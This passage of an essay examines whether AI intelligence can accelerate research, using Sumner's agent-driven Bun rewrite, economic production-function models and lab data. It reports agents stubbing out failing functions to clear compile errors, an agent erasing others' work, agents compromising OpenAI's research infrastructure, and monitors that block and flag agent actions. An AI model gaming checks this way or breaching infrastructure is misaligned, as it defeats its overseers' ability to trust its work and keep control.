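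They would also have to decide what counts as experience. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in November 2026 that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, but that fully autonomous cars still don't exist despite billions of hours of data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. How efficient a person seems depends on whether those years count, and whether the evolution of the visual system does too.

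### Uneven abilities

LeCun was answering Elon Musk, who had declared that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which he said he had found together with the company's AI model, Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) describes the exchange. Even if the proof holds up, the argument between the two men is partly about what to count. Invented scores for a machine and a person show the difficulty:

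| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 50 |
| Driving | 30 | 90 |
| Average with equal weights | 62.5 | 70 |
| Average if mathematics counts three times as much | 78.75 | 60 |

The person is more intelligent by one average and the machine by the other. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no choice of weights is correct, because nobody can list all possible goals and surroundings and say how much each should count. The choice matters less among people, because those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so most sensible weightings rank them similarly. There is no particular reason to expect the same pattern in a machine with a different design and training.

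Boaz expected an algorithm to reach an IQ of 300 soon. On a normal curve, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would score that high. A machine might answer every question on the test correctly, but a score of 300 would describe its rank among far more people than will ever exist.

The term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness dates from 2023, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*. Forecasters still often measure AI progress on a single scale. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who ranked successive AI models as a preschooler, a primary-school pupil and a clever teenager. Such a ranking assumes that machines acquire abilities in the same order as children, but a machine that can tackle research mathematics and can't drive has acquired them in a different order.

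Machines can have uneven abilities without being weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool people, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. We can therefore infer little about what AI can do in mathematics from LeCun's point about driving. A machine could be hopeless at driving and still be better than any person at designing AI systems, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. How well people with a high total IQ do is a poor guide to how well such a machine would do, whichever way one extrapolates.

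### Extrapolating from research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses differences between human researchers in "research taste", a narrower trait than IQ that means skill at choosing experiments, to estimate how much better a machine could choose them. This reverses Chollet's inference, since it starts from the belief that the best people are much better than the rest and extends the difference upwards.

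Invented figures can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the best researcher in 1,000, who is 3.09 SD above the average, learns 4 times as much as a typical one from the same computing budget. If each SD multiplies the amount learned by the same factor, that factor is 4^(1 ÷ 3.09), or about 1.57. A machine at 6.18 SD, twice as far above the average as that researcher, would learn 4², or 16, times as much as the typical researcher.

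If the best researcher were only twice as good as the typical one, the machine would be only 4 times as good. An error in the human figure therefore grows when a forecaster extrapolates from it to machines. That figure is hard to measure because researchers rarely choose experiments for the same project with the same budget, so colleagues have to judge one another's taste largely from past successes, which also depend on luck.

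Only about 1 person in 3 billion would be 6.18 SD above the average, so no sample of researchers can show whether the curve continues that far. Perhaps researchers would learn only 6 times as much from a perfect choice of experiments as from a typical one, because some results are impossible to guess in advance. The data on human researchers would look the same whether or not there is such a limit. The estimates for an IQ of 170 that start from the quarters of SMPY's top 1 per cent have a similar weakness, but they stay within the human range.

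## Whether computers do better on the other constraints

Chollet's argument assumes that a machine would run short of the same things as a gifted person. If it didn't, it could achieve far more than an equally intelligent person, even if extra intelligence adds little by itself. People run short of working hours, training, memory, motivation, good colleagues, money and permission, but software doesn't run short of all of these to the same degree.

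Many of these constraints mattered when Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in May 2026. He created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step on a computer. The agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. These figures are his own, and the model he used was his employer's product.

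### Working hours and thinking speed

An engineer works perhaps 1,800 hours a year and makes more mistakes when tired. Sumner's agents worked through the night and, according to his log, made 306 changes to the code between 2 and 3 a.m. one morning. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude ran at once. The table compares them with the three engineers, assuming that all 64 ran the whole time.

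| | Engineers | Agents | Agents ÷ engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 3 | 64 | 21 |
| Hours each works in 11 days | 54 | 264 | 4.9 |
| Work done per hour by each | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Multiplying the last column gives 33, and 11 days is a thirty-third of a year. On these assumptions, each agent got a third as much done in an hour as an engineer would have. The agents finished sooner because Sumner could run so many of them and they ran around the clock. The true figure per hour is probably higher, because the agents sometimes made only one change in an hour, and a slow disk could stop them for minutes.

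Agents can write code very fast. Sumner's produced 1,300 lines a minute at the peak, or about 20 per agent, but writing was a small part of the job. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, and none of it compiled. Most of the remaining time went into making it work.

Chollet wrote in 2017 that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but whose computers run at the normal speed. He guesses that progress would be about 50 times as fast, since the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Nobody can test that number, but if Chollet were right, the pace of progress would stay the same.

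OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. One agent running day and night for each researcher would give about the same figure. The figure measures running time, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

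Software doesn't get tired, but agents still do worse on long tasks. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that the model succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

### Years of training

Every scientist has to learn their field from the beginning because, as Yudkowsky points out, people can't copy and paste what they know into a newborn child. But a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers can handle.

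According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company didn't have to train each agent separately, whereas putting 30,000 people through a five-year doctorate would take 150,000 years of study. Anthropic counted the agents itself, however, and 30,000 agents aren't equivalent to 30,000 people with doctorates.

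Software is worse at learning on the job. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by Chollet, explains that a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, stop changing when training ends. After that, the model can't learn anything permanently from the people who use it. An engineer who spends three years on Bun learns its quirks, but a fresh copy of Claude has only its training and whatever text it receives.

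Sumner got around this by writing things down. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Other agents went through the whole program to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and recorded this in a second file. Every later agent could read both. This is much quicker than training a new engineer, but someone has to repeat it for each project, and it only passes on what people can put into words.

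### Memory and external tools

In the post quoted by Towell, Chollet says machines' advantages in memory and speed are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". For example, people can look up facts in a database and leave long calculations to a computer. Chollet went further when he wrote "We are our tools" in 2017.

He is right about storing facts, but a tool speeds up only the work that a person hands over to it. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day calculating and four hours deciding what to calculate. A computer that calculates instantly would save the four hours of calculating. To save the other four, it would have to do the engineer's thinking about what to calculate.

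Towell objects that a notebook stores items but doesn't let its owner relate more than about seven of them at a time. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of eight switches are up and off otherwise, and somebody sets the switches at random. A person who watches any seven of them will find that the lamp is on half the time, whatever positions those seven are in. Someone who looks at only seven switches at a time therefore won't find the rule, even with a notebook full of observations.

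The notebook is more useful once somebody has guessed the rule, because they can then go through the switches one at a time and write down "odd" or "even" after each, without keeping anything else in mind. Notes therefore help people follow a complicated rule much more than discover one. Towell also overstates the limit of seven a little. As he says, an experienced mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain why, so the limit applies to deliberate reasoning and not to everything a brain does.

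Chollet could reply that people can use a computer to search for the rule, as biologists use AlphaFold. They can, but then the computer would have found the pattern. If tools can do that part of the thinking too, it is hard to see why the person's brain should limit what the tools discover.

Current models can also consider only a limited amount of text at once. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* gives a maximum of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5, an early version of which Sumner used. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much. But if a line of code averages ten tokens, the old version of Bun was more than 5 million tokens long. No agent could see more than a fifth of it at once, so the agents needed their notebooks too.

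### Working in a team

Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who played chess against him as a team, even though they had thousands of times as much brain in total as he did. Yudkowsky attributes their defeat to how little information people can exchange by talking and writing.

Choosing moves by vote was a second problem for the team. If 101 players choose independently between two moves, and each has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one, the majority gets it right 98 per cent of the time. But if the better move is hard to see and each player has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority gets it right 2 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes the team worse. A much stronger player wins by finding moves that most people miss, and a majority vote won't pick those moves however many people take part. Still, thousands of amateurs in a forum are not much like a research team.

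Agents can read one another's work far faster than people can, but they can also interfere with it. About two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, one agent ran a command that set aside all the agents' unfinished changes, another brought them back, and another erased them. Sumner banned such commands and split the agents between four separate copies of the code.

After that, the agents barely needed to talk to one another. Constant discussion would have been a heavy load even for software, because a group of 64 contains 2,016 pairs, compared with three in a team of three. But an agent with the written guide could translate most of Bun's 1,448 Zig files without knowing what the others were doing, and few research problems can be split into such independent parts.

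Copies of one model may also share blind spots. If 101 copies always choose the same move, their vote is right only as often as a single copy is. Sumner had two agents review each piece of work. Sumner tried to make them more independent by showing them only the new code, without the reasoning behind it, and telling them to assume it was wrong. They caught real errors, such as code that released the same memory twice. This shows that a second copy can find some of the first one's mistakes, but not how many mistakes both miss.

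Agents can also reduce the time people spend waiting for colleagues. OpenAI says several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their questions to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

### Motivation

Persistence matters a great deal for people, and it comes easily to software, which can keep working without encouragement or career rewards. At one stage Bun had about 16,000 errors that stopped its code from compiling into a program that could run. Sumner calls that a massive number for one person but "not a crazy number for 64 claudes at once".

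But agents can follow an instruction without achieving what the person wanted. When Sumner told his agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This removed the errors, but the program lost what those functions did. An engineer who wanted Bun to work would have known that this didn't help. Sumner changed the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and within a few hours the problem had stopped.

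The motivation for the project came from Sumner, who was tired of going to bed worrying about crashes. Curiosity and a taste for hard problems lead some people to study questions nobody asked them to. Companies can get agents to persist without these traits, but they still rely on people to choose which problems are worth the effort.

### Laboratories, money and permission

Software can't do physical work on its own. This hardly matters in programming, or in AI research where the experiments run on computers. It matters more in biology, where a cell culture takes just as long to grow when a program has planned the experiment. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to design proteins could build its own biological machinery, and would then no longer need most of the human economy. But somebody with a laboratory would still have to make the first proteins for it.

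Agents need computing power instead of a salary. Sumner's agents used about $165,000 worth at the prices Anthropic charges customers, or roughly $10 an hour each if all 64 ran throughout. Three engineers would cost more than that for a year if each earned over $55,000. But Sumner says he didn't initially expect the project to work, and few programmers could risk $165,000 on such a project. Willison (2026) notes that one perk of working at Anthropic is not having to pay for the computing power.

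OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, now uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. Money therefore limits how many copies a researcher can run, even though each hour of work is cheap. OpenAI expects that the supply of computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

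Successful scientists gain freedom as their reputation brings them grants, posts and the trust of colleagues, but a more capable model can be given less freedom. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In August it found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and added restrictions. The computing power it allotted to experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in the following week. Extra work on other models offset about 85 per cent of this fall, so the restrictions changed what OpenAI worked on more than how much computing it did.

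Governments could impose much wider limits, which, unlike fatigue or slow learning, depend on what people decide. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules.

### Old constraints and new ones

The table groups the constraints by how they change when a program does the work. A constraint is new if able people usually have the quality in question, so it seldom holds them back.

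| Constraint | Change | What still limits software |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours and fatigue | Removed | More failures on long tasks |
| Years of training | Removed for extra copies | Little permanent learning on the job |
| Thinking speed | Eased | Waiting for tests and experiments |
| Memory and breadth | Eased | A maximum amount of text at once |
| Motivation | Eased | Following the words of an instruction but not its purpose |
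| Communication in a team | Eased | Clashes between agents, shared mistakes |
| Money | Eased per hour of work | The price of running many copies |
| Hands and laboratories | Unchanged | Physical experiments |
| Reputation and permission | Unchanged or tighter | Company restrictions, possible laws |
| Reliability | New | Mistakes that ruin a long task |
| Judgement | New | Choosing problems and recognising good results |
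| Supervision | New | The attention of the people in charge |

METR measures reliability by finding how long a task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. An employer would not keep a person who failed half the time, though, and in METR's 2025 paper on long tasks, models reached 80 per cent reliability only on tasks about a fifth as long. At that ratio, 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability would correspond to about three hours at 80 per cent.

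The tasks an agent can complete reliably will always be shorter than those it completes half the time. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and completes 16-hour tasks half the time. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5^(*t* ÷ 16). That gives an 80 per cent chance for tasks of about five hours, and a 99 per cent chance only for tasks of about 14 minutes. The gap METR measured is wider than in this simple model, probably because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

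Automatic tests can catch many of these mistakes. Bun's tests made almost 1.4 million checks on one type of computer, and Sumner didn't release the new version until it had passed them all. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust these tests to check a million new lines of code when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but his objection is fair, since Sumner himself lists 19 faults that the translation introduced despite the tests. But Rust's compiler rejects several common kinds of memory error that Zig's allows, and Sumner says the new version fixes 128 old bugs. Kelley also admits that he hadn't thought the technology could manage the rewrite.

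Bun was an unusually favourable case, because the old program showed what the new one should do. Anthropic reports that individual developers there moved ten software packages to new languages within a month, but every such project starts with an existing version to compare against. Researchers rarely have such a standard when they are trying to discover something new.

That makes judgement more important, and OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents' judgement lags behind. High-level planning is still a very small part of what the agents write. In September the company said its own measurements showed that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) describes the next goal, for March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions.

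Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. The share was under 1 per cent in February, according to Mint, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent in March. Anthropic rated its own work from internal messages and documents, and the figure does not measure how good the results are.

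Supervising agents takes up time that people used to spend on the work itself. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. It used an AI program to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear result. If each six-hour task takes an hour of a researcher's attention, including the final check, the researcher can supervise eight a day, which is six days' worth of work. Adding a thousand more agents wouldn't raise that number. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

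Anthropic's agents do too much for people to look at most of it. One automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If each record took ten minutes to read, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time staff to read all 100,000. Human supervisors therefore depend on other programs to choose the right records for them to read.

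## How far the remaining constraints hold research back

Software lowers the cost of thinking, but a laboratory with thousands of software agents still has to wait for experiments, buy computing power and check results. These needs slow research less if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, computing power or checking. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output from the amount of each input.

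### Thinking and everything else

Suppose research has two inputs, thinking and everything else, such as experiments, computing power and time. Both start at 1 and have a weight of one half. The speed of progress is then

speed = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × everything else^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(thinking × everything else). The table shows how many times faster progress gets when thinking increases and everything else stays at 1.

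| Elasticity | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.5 fits a project with six months of thinking followed by six months of waiting. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes about four hours, but the waiting still takes six months, so the project takes just over half as long as before. At higher elasticities, researchers can use extra thinking to avoid some of the waiting, for example by working out in advance which experiments would fail.

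Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on progress, but the ceiling can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson uses the value in the second row and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make progress in AI software about 30 times faster. He quotes researchers at Epoch AI, who argue that an acceleration would end when computing power ran short. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and use one from manufacturing as an example.

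In a reply to Chollet published by MIRI, Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would make progress 50 times as fast, while computers 1,000 times faster, with researchers at normal speed, would bring at most 5 times the progress. With equal weights, the first guess corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.08.

Equal weights can't produce both guesses, because they would make the two gains the same. An elasticity of 1 can produce both if thinking has a weight of about 0.57 and computers have a weight of at most 0.23, since 1,000^0.57 ≈ 50 and 1,000^0.23 ≈ 5. That leaves a weight of at least 0.2 for things that neither change would speed up. These are only guesses, but Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI would require an elasticity near zero or a very small weight for thinking.

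### Measuring the elasticity in AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should use much more computing power per employee as the relative price falls. When the relative price of computing power halves, a company with an elasticity of 2 uses four times as much per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 uses only 1.4 times as much.

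Whitfill and Wu used this method to estimate an elasticity of 2.58. But a test on a small model may not show what works in a large one, so they also estimated a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing power got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate's margin of error includes zero.

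With equal weights and an elasticity of 2.58, 1,000 times as much thinking would speed up progress about 330 times, but with an elasticity of zero it would make no difference. So the answer depends almost entirely on whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate if the simpler version were correct. That favours the version with large experiments, but they had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if this ratio changed.

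*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate of the ratio, in which 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. That is nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of research, but a 27-fold gap shows how little outsiders know about the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues call the attempt to measure the elasticity inconclusive.

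Other evidence on small experiments is also mixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and might learn to do it better. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. If so, better software would be worth less to a company that couldn't also buy more computers.

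If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can also run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so "everything else" grows along with thinking. Whitfill and Wu's second version leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the largest models grow in step with efficiency. But a laboratory could stop making its models bigger for a while and use the freed computing power for more experiments.

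A ceiling can also move when researchers change their methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Applying the second row of the table to computing power in 2010 would have implied that no amount of it could speed up progress more than 32 times. By 2024 companies were using over a hundred million times as much as in 2010, often for very large models that nobody could have trained before. The formula assumes that research methods stay the same, so it works better for the next few years than for the next few decades.

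### When people still do some of the thinking

So far the formula has treated all thinking as something software can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead supposes that AI can do only a share α of research tasks, and that people have to do the rest. If AI labour becomes unlimited and σ, now the elasticity between tasks, is below 1, research capacity can grow to at most

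1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times what people could do alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, the results are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

With 50 per cent of tasks automated, the gain is 4 times, not the 2 times in the earlier table, because the people who used to do those tasks can now help with the rest. Most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Progress could therefore seem slow for years while AI takes over more of the work, and then speed up sharply.

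The first row uses the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads". This share isn't exactly α, since Claude also helps with much of the other work, so the true limit may be higher than 1.8. Still, a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and speed up only modestly.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the same research effort produces less and less progress. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in farming and medicine. David Thorstad uses such evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion. He reasons that if each improvement in AI is harder than the last, a self-improving machine will need more and more work to make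 the same gain.

Diminishing returns don't rule out a big temporary acceleration, though. If there were 21 doublings in the period Bloom and colleagues studied, each took about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. Suppose the number of researchers in such a field suddenly rises tenfold and stays there, and that ten times as many researchers get ten times as much done. The next doubling then takes a fifth of a year instead of two years, and each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. The field achieves 17 doublings in about 13 years before its pace falls back to one every two years. At the old pace, those 17 doublings would have taken 34 years.

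Progress can also speed up even as discoveries get harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating what others had done. An intelligence explosion would need AI researchers to multiply faster than problems get harder.

Chan and colleagues compare the two rates with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort eventually makes software 2.8 times as efficient (2^1.5). Once AI does all the research, the same computers can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the doubling that started the cycle, so progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, the software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, and each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

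Ho and Whitfill estimated values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

Computing power could easily limit progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), the returns fall by a factor of about three if computing power has a weight of two thirds and the elasticity is 1. Returns of 1.2 and 1.9 would then drop to 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of exploding. Diminishing returns alone don't settle the question in Thorstad's favour, but together with a need for more computing power they might. Ho and Whitfill want companies to test this by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

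### Intelligence, institutions and adoption

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks how much extra intelligence would achieve. He lists factors that could limit its benefits, including slow experiments, missing data, laws and the unpredictability of some systems. He expects very capable AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, and predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

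That is about ten times the normal pace, and Amodei imagines it coming from millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate. In the table, 1,000 times as much thinking brings a tenfold gain at an elasticity of 0.83. Amodei therefore agrees with Chollet that surroundings limit what intelligence can do, but he thinks there is a lot of progress to make before reaching that limit.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that individual intelligence hasn't been humanity's bottleneck since people acquired language. Language let people pool what they knew, and progress then came from the knowledge and institutions they built up together. This explains well why we live differently from people 10,000 years ago, since our brains are much the same. But because brains have changed so little, history can't show what better ones would have added. Like the water on the tomato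 plots, brains could limit progress without explaining any of the differences between then and now.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress how slowly people adopt new technology. Their example is electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. They expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

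This argument is stronger for hospitals and factories than for the companies that make AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. But slow adoption elsewhere could still hold those companies back, because their customers pay for some of the computing power needed for the next model.

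Cunningham and colleagues think progress will probably accelerate first in fields where a computer can quickly check the result, such as mathematics and software. If so, AI should already have sped up research more in fields that need fewer experiments.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so extra thinking should help them more than most researchers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

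OpenAI also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

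Within about a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. That is 2.4 per cent of the total, but experts had hardly begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries that some of those without a Lean version may contain serious errors.

People can't check mathematics nearly as fast as the model writes it. If a specialist needed 40 hours for each manuscript, all 722 would take 16 years of full-time work. Some may take much longer. One mathematician found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin" (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts for an earlier and much smaller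 release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness.

Software can do more of the checking. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and mathematicians have to understand an argument before they can build on it. Very little seems to keep AI from producing correct theorems, but mathematicians' reading time is already the bottleneck on how much they understand.

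### Software

Software companies can test most of their work on a computer, but writing code is only part of making a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with everything else. Human review is now also a constraint on Anthropic's engineers.

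We can put these numbers into the production function, with coding at 2.8 times its old level and releases at 1.3 times theirs. If coding has a weight of one half, the elasticity is about 0.3, but the same numbers also fit an elasticity of 1 with a weight of about a quarter. So we can't tell from these two numbers alone how important coding is and how easily it replaces other inputs. With 1,000 times as much coding, releases would rise to 1.35 times the old level in the first case and to almost 6 times in the second.

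Both readings also assume that everything except coding stays the same. This is mostly true in the short run, because companies keep their existing staff and procedures. They may get more out of AI once they reorganise the work around it, as factories did with electricity. The number of releases is a crude measure too, since each release may now contain more new features.

### Biology

Biologists depend much more on physical experiments. Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to learn more slowly in biology than in mathematics or programming, because feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that could design it instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight, making development only 1.25 times as fast.

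Choosing better drug candidates could save far more time than designing them faster. If nine out of ten candidates fail during testing, a system that could identify the successful one in advance would produce ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials. Nobody knows what share of these failures is predictable without testing the drugs on people. The elasticity in biology depends largely on that share, because accurate predictions would let thinking replace experiments.

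In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory skill. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

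The trial used models from the middle of 2025, which are now well behind the best ones. It also tested beginners, who may have struggled to handle the equipment. An experienced biologist already knows how to do that and might gain much more from advice on which experiment to run. The result is evidence that knowledge from a chatbot doesn't easily replace practice, but it doesn't show how much AI could speed up expert research.

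### AI research

AI research falls between software and biology. The experiments run on computers and produce clear scores, but the largest are slow and expensive. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. A company that trained each new model from scratch, one after another, could produce only about four generations a year, however clever its researchers were. It could partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient.

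Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By their figures, software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. Capabilities rise by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one. Each extra point would therefore have to make research about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15 per cent, more productive.

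They then estimate how much each point has helped so far. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when models scored 16 points lower, there was no clear evidence of any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which hasn't been enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

Both figures could be wrong by enough to reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. But they think the engineers exaggerated, and research needs computing power as well as engineers. If engineering had a weight of one half and the elasticity were 1, making engineers four times as productive would only double the pace of research, a gain of about 4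 per cent per point. The latest models may also add more per point than earlier ones, which an average over 16 points would hide.

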